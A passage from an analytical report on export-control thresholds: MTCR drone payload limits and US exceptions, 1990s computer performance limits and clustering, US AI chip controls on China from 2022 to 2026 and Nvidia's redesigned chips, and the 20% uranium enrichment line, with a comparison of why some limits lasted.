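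A designer can trade range for payload, which makes the payload limit harder to apply. Imagine a drone that can fly 3,000 km with 600 kg of fuel and 400 kg of equipment, which is under the limit. If its owner replaces 200 kg of fuel with bombs, the payload rises to 600 kg, which is over the limit, and the drone can still fly roughly 2,000 km, provided the airframe can take the load.

MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) requires governments to take this trade-off into account. It also defines range as the one-way distance a drone can fly on full tanks at its most economical speed, regardless of the reach of its radio link. An exporter therefore cannot avoid the controls by arguing that the operator would lose contact after 200 km. MTCR's *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a guide to part of the list, warns that a system's real capability may differ greatly from the manufacturer's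 specifications.

China's Wing Loong II, an armed drone that first flew in 2017, can carry up to 480 kg of bombs and missiles, according to the maker's figures reported by Associated Press (2017). That is just under the MTCR's Category I limit. China is not an MTCR partner but agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, so the number looks deliberate. However, Shephard Media's *China takes wraps off Wing Loong 2* attributes the payload to the limitations of Chinese engines. EDR Magazine's *A new MALE from China* gives a total payload of 680 kg, including 200 kg inside the aircraft. The MTCR counts mission equipment as well as weapons as payload, so that figure would put the drone in Category I.

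### Buyers who went elsewhere

The United States made few exceptions to the presumption. The exceptions included exports of Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all MTCR partners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The United States refused Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which then bought comparable drones from China. Janes (2020) lists Algeria, Egypt, Indonesia and Iraq as other users of armed Chinese drones.

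By 2018 ten countries operated Category I drones and more than 15 had models just below the limit, according to a RAND study summarised in C4ISRNET's *Strict export regulations may be costing US industry billions in foreign sales*. China had also agreed to set up a factory in Saudi Arabia for up to 300 drones. The head of General Atomics, which makes the American Reaper, complained that US export policy was giving competitors at least 20 years of customers.

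Turkey took even more of the market with a much smaller aircraft, the Bayraktar TB2. It carries about 150 kg, so Turkey, an MTCR partner, can sell it without facing the presumption of denial. The TB2's success in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine showed that a drone can matter in a war with far less than 500 kg of payload. The 500 kg limit was a proxy for the ability to deliver a crude nuclear bomb, and it was never a good guide to usefulness in conventional fighting.

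### The US exceptions of 2020 and 2025

In March 2018 the United States asked the other partners to treat slower drones more leniently. Ford (2020), the State Department official in charge, explained why in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*. He argued that most modern drones that met the 1987 definition were poor vehicles for a nuclear weapon, and that refusing to sell them left the market to suppliers who cared less about who was buying. He concluded that even wise standards can become outdated if they rest on fixed technical parameters, and mentioned that the department was trying to define irresponsible conduct in cyberspace by its effects rather than the tools used.

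The partners discussed the proposal for more than two years but never agreed, and any one of them could block it. In July 2020 the US decided on its own to treat Category I drones with a maximum speed below 800 km/h as if they belonged to Category II. The Reaper cruises at about 370 km/h, so it qualified easily. Cruise missiles remained under the old policy. Ford argued that the change was consistent with the guidelines because a government may overcome a presumption for good reason. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* (Kimball, 2020) also points to years of lobbying by weapons manufacturers.

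The exception added a speed threshold to the original weight and range limits, but it changed less than its supporters had hoped. Exporters of civilian models still needed a licence for every country except Canada, according to BIS's *UAV Policy FAQs*, and only the standard for judging applications had changed. Sales hardly changed. The *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) from CNAS, a Washington think tank, lists 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made 65% of them, China 26% and the United States 8%.

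CNAS blames American adherence to the MTCR for the rise of these competitors. That is plausible for the early years, when the United States was turning buyers away, but the poor sales after 2020 suggest other obstacles mattered too. Turkey delivered quickly, and American officials refused some customers for other reasons. For instance, they did not supply large drones to Ukraine because they feared Russia would capture the technology. Once buyers had trained their crews on another country's drones, the United States could not easily win them back by relaxing the limit.

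The US government loosened its policy twice more in 2025. In January the outgoing Biden administration allowed more flexibility for partners with strong export controls. On 15 September the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (2025) gives the F-16 as the comparison. The MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft, even though a fighter can carry a heavy bomb much further than 300 km. The new policy removes that inconsistency, but it also means payload, range and speed no longer decide how the US government treats a drone sale.

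Officials still consider each sale individually, including the risk that it will help spread weapons of mass destruction. Kuramitsu (2025) reports in *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* that the change could clear the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. The US had earlier refused Saudi Arabia, among other countries. The MTCR still lists the threshold of 300 km and 500 kg, and other partners can keep applying the presumption to their own exports.

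It is uncertain how much danger the looser policy adds. Some experts have long feared that a hostile state could turn large drones into cruise missiles, but two RAND reports played down this risk, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear whether any country was trying to do so. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018 that an exception for drones could later help to justify one for conventionally armed missiles. The January 2025 guidance went some way in that direction, since it applied to certain Category I military missiles as well as to drones, according to CSIS's *Missile Technology Control Regime Reform*.

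## What happened when computing power itself was limited?

The US government has limited exports of computing power twice. In the 1990s it limited the speed of computers sold to countries such as China and Russia, then raised the limit almost a thousandfold in ten years as ordinary computers became fast enough to reach it. Since October 2022 it has limited the AI chips that companies can sell to China. Nvidia twice designed chips that fell just within the limits, and officials tightened the rules each time. In 2026 they began to license a chip more than three times as powerful as their main threshold allows. The chip limits have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, though nobody knows exactly by how much, and have given them a strong reason to buy Chinese chips.

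### Counting operations in the 1990s

Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which they calculated from a machine's specifications without running any programs on it. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, explain that fast computers help with weapons design, battlefield management and the simulation of nuclear explosions. Simulating a nuclear explosion also requires data from real tests, so a fast computer is most useful to a country that has already tested nuclear weapons.

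At first, a single limit applied to exports in general. From 1996, officials sorted countries into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while sales to countries such as Iran were essentially banned. The table tracks the limit for the third tier, which included China, Russia and India.

| Announced | Level above which an export needed a licence (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
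| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian ones |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit doubled about once a year on average. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the speed that counted as high-performance in 1992.

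Officials based increases in the limit on what manufacturers were about to sell. In August 2000 they expected an eight-processor machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The 2002 limit matched the performance of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors.

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), objected that this method ignored the danger. A government-sponsored study had listed 172 military applications that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found that the president's report justifying the new limit covered only 22 of them and did not explain how any would affect national security. Two years later GAO made a similar complaint about the increase to 190,000 MTOPS, calling it "not adequately justified", according to IT World Canada's *GAO*.

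The auditors' criticism was reasonable, but a limit based on military use would have been hard to set. Engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2000, a single mass-market processor was three or four times as fast. A limit low enough to prevent such work would have stopped American companies from selling ordinary office computers.

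Foreign competition explains less of the loosening than the industry claimed. A 1995 Stanford study had concluded that exports of fast computers could not be controlled, partly because the machines were available worldwide, and the government relied on that study when it raised the limits in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for this claim. American manufacturers reported losing no sales in third-tier countries to foreign rivals, and GAO testimony on a related review, also titled *Export Controls*, concluded that those countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-American suppliers.

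Some buyers evaded the licence requirement. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers this way, and after two years of negotiations Russia agreed to move them to a civilian computing centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence, and the computer later went back to the United States. China did not allow American officials to check on delivered computers until 1998. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some for computers that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

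### Clusters of small computers

A bigger problem was that buyers could connect many slow computers and divide the work among them instead of buying a fast one, which engineers call clustering. By 1999 people had built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. Each computer in these clusters was slow enough to export without a licence.

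GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason. It pictured one such cluster at a research centre in India, a third-tier country. Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security".

Clusters were an imperfect substitute. Experts at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told the auditors that a cluster was easier to build than to run. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. Clusters also lose time on problems in which one computer has to wait for another's results.

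The auditors also called MTOPS an invalid measure. The rating depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored how quickly data moved between the processor, the memory and other machines. Two computers with the same rating could differ in real performance by a factor of two.

By January 2001 President Clinton wanted to end the controls altogether, but a 1997 law required them. An attempt to repeal that law failed in the House in 2003 by 217 votes to 207.

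### The new measure of 2006

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS in December 2005, and the United States adopted the new measure the following April. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) describes the aim as separating specialised supercomputers from machines built out of cheap, common processors. The new measure, adjusted peak performance, gives each type of processor a weight:

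adjusted peak performance = 0.9 × speed of vector processors + 0.3 × speed of other processors

A vector processor applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, which suits many weapons calculations. Speed is measured here in trillions of calculations per second on 64-bit numbers, the long, precise kind that scientists use. The new limit was 0.75, which a vector supercomputer reached at 0.83 trillion calculations per second and a cluster of ordinary processors reached at 2.5 trillion. Officials chose the figure partly because Chinese clusters were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

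Even with the better measure, the limit needed regular increases. The Bureau of Industry and Security raised it after a Wassenaar decision of December 2009, and two later Federal Register rules, *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016), raised it again.

The 2006 formula also left out calculations on short numbers, because officials thought counting them made cheap processors look more powerful than they were. AI developers later came to rely on those calculations, since neural networks can learn well with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. Officials who wanted to control AI chips therefore needed another measure.

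### The AI chip rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States announced that from 21 October companies would need licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, and that it would refuse most applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gives China's military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance as the reasons. The rule also restricted the equipment Chinese factories need to make their own advanced chips.

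A chip needed a licence if it crossed two thresholds. One was for processing power, which the rule calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Officials later named the result total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Many chips work twice as fast on numbers half as long, and multiplying the speed by the length of the numbers cancels this out. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, scores 4,800 either way, which was the threshold. If a chip scores differently at different lengths, the highest score counts. Officials take the speed from the manufacturer's manual or brochure, so they do not have to test anything.

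The other threshold was 600 gigabytes per second for the interconnect, the links through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so fast chips sit idle when the links are slow. In principle, this threshold dealt with the clustering problem of the 1990s, because buyers could still connect the permitted chips but would get less performance from them.

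Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the threshold. Its interconnect runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

### The A800 and the H800

A chip needed a licence only if it crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia had to lower just one figure. Within weeks it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with the same processing power but an interconnect slowed to 400 gigabytes per second.

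In 2023 Nvidia did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, also had a 400-gigabyte interconnect but kept the H100's 989 trillion operations a second. Its TPP was about 15,800, more than three times the threshold, yet Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence.

Engineers could work around the slower links. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and published its methods in December 2024. It set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, and arranged the model so that each piece of text needed data from only a few groups of chips. These workarounds took skill and used some of the chips' capacity, but the model was competitive with leading American ones.

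### The revision of October 2023

A year after the first rule, officials acknowledged that chips below its thresholds could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect threshold, so a TPP of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. The change covered both the A800 and the H800.

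The revision also added a threshold for performance density, to stop companies from buying many smaller chips instead. Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. The A100 has an area of 826 mm², so its density is 4,992 / 826 = 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. Each would still have needed a licence, because its density would still have been 6.04.

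Exporters of somewhat weaker data-centre chips to China had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an objection. This lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for chips with a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, stayed within all of these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below 2,400. Its area is about 814 mm², so its density is 2.9.

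| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Performance density | Licence for China, 2022 rule | Licence for China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing power, which made it poor for training. But Nvidia gave it the full 900-gigabyte-per-second interconnect, which the rules no longer restricted, and faster memory than the H100. When a finished model answers users' questions, the chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20's faster memory made it good at this work. This use became more important as companies built models that reason at length before answering.

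### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered other chips with similar memory or interconnect speeds, which brought back a limit like the one officials had dropped in 2023. Three months later the administration reversed the decision and assured Nvidia that sales could resume (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August President Trump said that the government would take 15% of the revenue. By then Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, saying it might contain hidden controls, and few sales followed.

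In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department began considering export applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of a given chip to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips first, and buyers had to show that they had security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes.

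The licence threshold stayed at 4,800, but the level at which an exporter could expect a refusal had risen more than fourfold. The government had decided that selling older chips to China was worth the risk, partly to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Unlike in the 1990s, ordinary products had not overtaken the old figure.

Few H200s had reached China by July 2026, when Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By then the department had licensed a wider group of buyers, according to Li's *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (2026).

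China was also holding up sales, because buyers needed its permission to import the chips. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent, two of the country's largest internet companies, had received their first deliveries. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

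A chip's listed performance matters much less when a sale depends on who the buyer is, and reporters have also questioned how carefully the department checks buyers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), the New York Times reported in November that the department had cleared New Matrix, a Beijing company, to assemble H200 servers even though its office was empty and it had ties to a blacklisted firm.

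### Smuggled chips

Smugglers have also supplied chips that the rules were meant to keep out. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty.

The think tank CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because investigators know only about the shipments that are caught. AI chips are easier to hide than 1990s supercomputers were, and buyers can use them without the manufacturer's help.

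### How much computing power did China lose?

No one can directly measure what Chinese companies would have bought without the limits, but Huawei's output gives a sense of scale. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese AI chips, could produce at most 200,000 of them that year. Its best chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, had a TPP of about 12,500, so that output would have equalled roughly 160,000 H200s. Two companies allowed 100,000 H200s each could therefore buy more computing power than Huawei was expected to produce in all of 2025. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and Chinese output has grown since, but a large gap is plausible.

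By the same measure, 140,000 smuggled H100-class chips would have nearly matched Huawei's output. They would have made up for a good part of the loss, though at higher prices and without Nvidia's support.

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In a late 2025 paper on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower general knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. These statements are strong evidence that the limits mattered, since a company gains little by admitting such a weakness. The best Chinese open-weight models were still some months behind American ones in late 2026, although chips are only one possible reason.

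### Did the limits help Chinese industry?

Critics argue that the controls created the competitors they were meant to hold back. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Domestic chips dominated that market by August 2026, according to James. Chinese chip designers now had customers who might otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and revenue from them to develop better products.

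Huawei has also returned to linking many slower chips together, the method that defeated the MTOPS limits. Its CloudMatrix system, introduced in 2025, links 384 Ascend chips and performs about 300 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's comparable system at the time reached about 180 quadrillion with 72 much faster chips. Huawei's system uses several times as much electricity, but this is less of a problem in China, where power is plentiful.

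The comparison with the 1990s is imperfect, however. The limit then applied to whole computers, so anyone building a cluster could buy as many processors as they could afford. Huawei has to make its chips or have them made, and restrictions on manufacturing equipment limit how many it can get. Those restrictions probably slow Chinese chipmakers more than the TPP threshold helps them.

China was also trying to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Huawei introduced its first Ascend training chip in 2019, and the government had made self-sufficiency in semiconductors a goal years earlier. The American limits made the effort more urgent and gave it a guaranteed market. China's own import restrictions now have much the same effect and would continue to protect Huawei even if the United States dropped its limits.

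The claim that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient rests mainly on DeepSeek. Its engineers had good reason to look for ways to get more out of slow interconnects, and they found some. But they trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally, so V3 shows how little the 2022 rule restricted training and is weaker evidence of what a stricter rule would have done. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with far more chips could adopt them too.

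## Why did some limits last longer than others?

The limits that lasted longest placed little burden on law-abiding users. Those that were removed, or that officials had to keep raising, had begun to restrict ordinary products or hurt influential people at home. Officials and companies often cited foreign competition as the reason for changes, but it explains fewer of them than they suggested.

| Limit | First value | Latest value | In force | Source of the number | Main way round | What ended or changed it |
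|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness of satellite images | 1 m (24-hour delay on sharper images) | 0.25 m | 1990s to 2020 | Rivals' existing and planned satellites | Foreign images | A 2020 rule that compares each system with the market |
| Civilian GPS error | 100 m | 100 m | 1990 to 2000 | Accuracy the designers had expected | Correction signals | Widespread corrections, progress with regional jamming |
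| Exported encryption keys | 40 bits | 56 bits | 1992 to 2000 | A deal between the NSA and industry | Foreign products, published code | Opposition from companies and Congress |
| Weight of civil drones (US registration) | 250 g | 250 g | Since 2015 | Energy of a fatal blow | 249 g drones | No change in the US; Japan and the UK went down to 100 g |
| Exported military drones | 500 kg for 300 km | Same | Since 1987 | Weight of a crude nuclear bomb | Chinese and Turkish drones | US exceptions in 2020 and 2025 |
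| Exported computers | 195 MTOPS | 190,000 MTOPS | 1992 to 2006 | What manufacturers were about to sell | Clusters | A new measure |
| AI chips for China | TPP of 4,800 and 600 GB/s | TPP of 4,800, or a lower TPP with high density | Since 2022 | Just below the leading chip of the time | Redesigned chips, smuggling | Tighter rules in 2023 and 2025, easier licences in 2026 |

### Where the numbers came from

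Officials based these limits on a model of harm, what rivals sold, what the state could still defeat, or bargaining. Most limits were based on at least two of these.

The 250 g and 500 kg drone limits both began with a model of harm, and they have stayed in the rules for 11 and 39 years respectively. They have probably lasted because a competitor's new product doesn't make a number based on harm look out of date. The quality of the models can't be the reason, since the 250 g figure rests on casualty estimates for a nuclear war and the 500 kg figure on the weight of a crude atomic bomb. The 500 kg military limit also formally remains because any partner in the missile regime can block a change.

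According to the National Research Council, the GPS limit also began with a concern about harm, in a Joint Chiefs report on how adversaries might exploit the system. But the final figure matched the designers' old forecast.

A limit based on the market has to change whenever products improve. The satellite and computer rules lasted many years, but no value in the computer rule lasted more than a few. The 1996 increase relied on the Stanford study, *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), which concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already impossible to control and that machines of 7,000 would be by 1997. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers in countries such as China. It chose 2,000 for military buyers, and officials could not explain to GAO where that figure came from.

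The study used six criteria to judge whether officials could control a computer: its power, its size, its price, how easily owners could upgrade it, how many units the makers sold, and whether they sold them through dealers. These criteria are sensible, but GAO found the cutoffs vague. For instance, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult could be anywhere from 200 to several thousand.

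The 40-bit limit on encryption was based on what the state could break, so it became outdated as everyone else's computers improved. The 56-bit limit was part of a bargain over key recovery that lasted about two years.

A 1998 follow-up to the Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, sets three conditions for a computer limit to work:

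- Some important military problems require fast computers.
- Countries of concern have the skills and resources to work on those problems.
- Fast computers have features that let officials control them.

Together, these conditions mean that a useful limit has to lie between the performance that is already too widespread to control (C) and the performance that a dangerous use requires (N). In 1995, C was about 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, already too high for a limit to prevent work like the design of the F-22 fighter. Other American military programs used 10,000 MTOPS or more, which left some room above C. But C rose every year while N stayed the same, and the 1998 study found computer controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past".

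### Four ways round a limit

A company can design a product to fall just under a legal threshold. Economists call a threshold a notch if a small change in behaviour around it brings a large change in tax or legal treatment. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that carmakers responded to notches in an American tax on inefficient cars, and in mandatory fuel economy labels, by fine-tuning their ratings so that cars just qualified for better treatment. A tiny improvement brings a large reward only when a car is already close to a notch.

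DJI's 249 g drones and Nvidia's H20 chip were also designed to fall just under legal limits. A tax can avoid encouraging such designs by rising smoothly, but an exporter either needs a licence or does not. Regulators can make each step smaller by adding tiers, as the 2023 chip rule did, but Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall just under the lower tier.

Users can also restore the missing performance themselves. GPS users added correction signals, programmers added encryption to software exported without it, and computer buyers linked machines into clusters. Owners of some computers could add processors after delivery without the manufacturer's knowledge. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which countries of concern had done this to American machines, and the agencies produced none. GAO still recommended that officials consider either judging each computer by the fastest configuration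 it could reach or requiring hardware changes that would prevent upgrades.

Customers can get around a limit without any engineering by buying elsewhere, as foreign customers did with Chinese drones and non-American encryption. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad* explains that renting can have the same effect, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could pay to use one in another country. The US government had no remedy of this kind against Turkish drones, but the rented chips were still American, so it could respond with its remote-access rule of November 2026, which also required licences for five more countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

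The last way around a limit is to exploit a badly chosen measure, as Nvidia did when it slowed the links in the A800 and H800. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once a government uses them for control. The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

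Before the 2022 chip rule, interconnect speed was a fair guide to a chip's usefulness for training, because manufacturers had little reason to pair a powerful processor with slow links. The rule gave Nvidia a reason to do so, and Nvidia could then reduce interconnect speed a lot while making the chip only slightly less useful for training.

Goodhart's law matters less when the measure is closely tied to the harm. A drone's weight remains a good guide to how hard it hits even when DJI designs drones to weigh just under the limit, though weight was never a good guide to the threat to privacy.

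### Why limits loosened, and why some tightened

Foreign supply is a good explanation for the American exceptions on military drones, since customers the United States refused did buy from China. It fits the other cases less well. The United States loosened its satellite limit before any foreign satellite operator sold sharper images, and it stopped degrading GPS when Russia's rival system was in disrepair. Foreign encryption was on sale for years before the government relaxed its limits on encryption.

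In 1998, GAO found little foreign competition in computers. Only three companies, all Japanese, competed with American manufacturers worldwide. Two reported no sales to countries such as China and Russia, and the third gave no usable figures. One German company had made several sales to such countries. Japan and Germany had export controls much like the American ones. China, India and Russia built their own machines, but only in small numbers and, by American estimates, with no more than about 2,500 MTOPS.

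The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept, and that the test should be whether buyers could find such computers anywhere in the world, including American ones. The department was partly right, because foreign officials told GAO that they did not enforce American rules on reselling unlicensed American computers. But its argument relied on leaks and second-hand sales, which officials could have tried to reduce and for which the department had no figures.

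Technical progress explains the computer limits much better. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) called fixed thresholds for supercomputers obsolete and favoured indexing them. Once ordinary computers exceed a limit, officials spend their time approving harmless sales. In fiscal year 1995, before the limit rose, the Commerce Department approved 395 computer exports and refused one. Two years later, it approved 42 and refused six. The old limit mostly created paperwork, though it may have stopped more than one sale, since applicants withdrew another 63 requests in 1995.

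Governments do not always loosen a limit as technology improves, however. Small drones became far more capable, and Japan and the UK responded by lowering their thresholds. AI chips became several times faster after 2022, yet the American licence threshold stayed at 4,800.

Harm to domestic users accounts for more of the pattern. Degraded GPS hurt American drivers, pilots and soldiers, and weak encryption hurt American software companies and their customers. These groups could pressure the government. Diffie and Landau point out that Vice President Al Gore, who announced the end of the encryption limits, was running for president and needed Silicon Valley's support. Drone registration was too small a burden to provoke similar pressure.

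The burden on users is a weaker explanation for the export limits on computers, because Americans could still buy as fast a machine as they liked. The complaints came from manufacturers, whose losses are hard to establish. China took only about 3% of American exports of computers and components in 2004, according to figures in McLoughlin and Fergusson. Export controls may have held that share down, but by then the limit was so high that few ordinary customers would have bought a machine fast enough to reach it.

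The restrictions on AI chips cost Nvidia sales but do little harm to American AI companies, which compete with Chinese customers for the same chips. That probably made the rules easier to tighten. Foreign competition did not stand in the way of tighter rules for civil drones, because a national registration rule covers every drone flown in the country, wherever its manufacturer is based.

### The 20% line for uranium

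A much older limit, used to classify enriched uranium, has proved durable. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, typically to more than 90% for weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, treats 20% as the line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium.

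Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace the line to a 1954 memo by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The United States wanted to export research reactors without giving any country enough fuel for a bomb. Hafstad estimated the uranium needed for a one-kiloton explosion, which is small for a nuclear weapon, as

M = 2 / ε^1.7 kg

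where ε is the share of uranium-235. At 93% enrichment the answer is 2.3 kg, and at 20% it is 31 kg. At 10% the formula gives 100 kg, but Hafstad considered it unreliable at such low levels and, citing the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, treated 10% uranium as safe in any quantity.

A limit based only on harm would therefore have been 10%. Hafstad accepted up to 20% because reactors would work nearly as well with 20% fuel as with weapon-grade fuel. To make up for the extra risk, he proposed that no country hold more of this fuel than the formula allowed, which was 31 kg at 20%.

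The 31 kg quantity limit failed almost immediately. One common type of reactor held 20 to 30 kg of 20% fuel, so refuelling a single reactor would take a country over the limit. In 1958 the United States abandoned the 20% line as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. It had shipped almost 18 tonnes by 1978, when fears about the spread of nuclear weapons led it to start developing low-enriched fuels as a replacement. The 20% line came back and became the international standard, but the quantity limit was not restored.

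The 20% limit on uranium enrichment had several advantages over the other limits. Enrichment is a property of the bomb material, and uranium at 10% is no easier to explode now than it was in 1954. Better centrifuges make the limit easier to exceed, but they don't bring ordinary reactor fuel above it, whereas ordinary computers became fast enough to pass the 2,000 MTOPS limit. Inspectors can also measure enrichment from a sample, and few countries can supply enriched uranium. Once engineers had developed suitable fuels, most research reactors no longer needed uranium enriched above 20%.

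There is also a technical reason not to set the limit much lower. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, compares the danger of fresh fuel with that of the plutonium that builds up while a reactor runs. Fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, and some of that turns into plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. Below a certain point, further cuts in enrichment replace the danger from uranium with danger from plutonium.

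The 20% limit is still weak for fuel enriched to slightly less than 20%, which some new reactor designs would use in large amounts. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, discusses a recent analysis of whether such fuel could be used in weapons. Hafstad said it could, with "the utmost ingenuity" and enough material. The forgotten quantity limit addressed this problem.

### What the limits achieved

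A limit can be worth having even if it eventually fails. It may delay an adversary, let the government see who is buying, or give the government something to trade.

Encryption controls seem to have gained the most time, which Diffie and Landau put at forty years. The gain from computer limits varied between countries. A 1998 Energy Department study, summarised by GAO, found that fast computers would help China's nuclear weapons programme most, especially if a treaty banned testing. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much. A new nuclear state would probably build a simple design, for which a personal computer was enough. The tests of May 1998 gave India and Pakistan data that let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, so limiting their access to those machines became more valuable.

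The computer rules also produced some information. Exporters had to record every sale above 2,000 MTOPS and report the unlicensed ones, which made up almost 96% of exports in the two years before GAO's review. But some companies named a dealer as the final user. Inspectors who visited a computer could confirm that it was there but not how it was being used, which Energy Department experts thought a user could easily hide.

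The government used the prospect of looser limits as leverage to get encryption companies to promise key recovery, and later to claim a share of Nvidia's Chinese revenue. The key recovery promises had little effect.

Nobody can say with confidence what would have happened without the limits. Weapons programmes are secret, and buyers who expect a refusal may never apply. Companies also change their products in advance, so licensing records do not show the strong encryption that an American company decided not to develop. The government could have studied the danger more closely but often did not. The Defense Department made no threat assessment before the 1996 computer decision because, a former official told GAO, nobody had asked it to.

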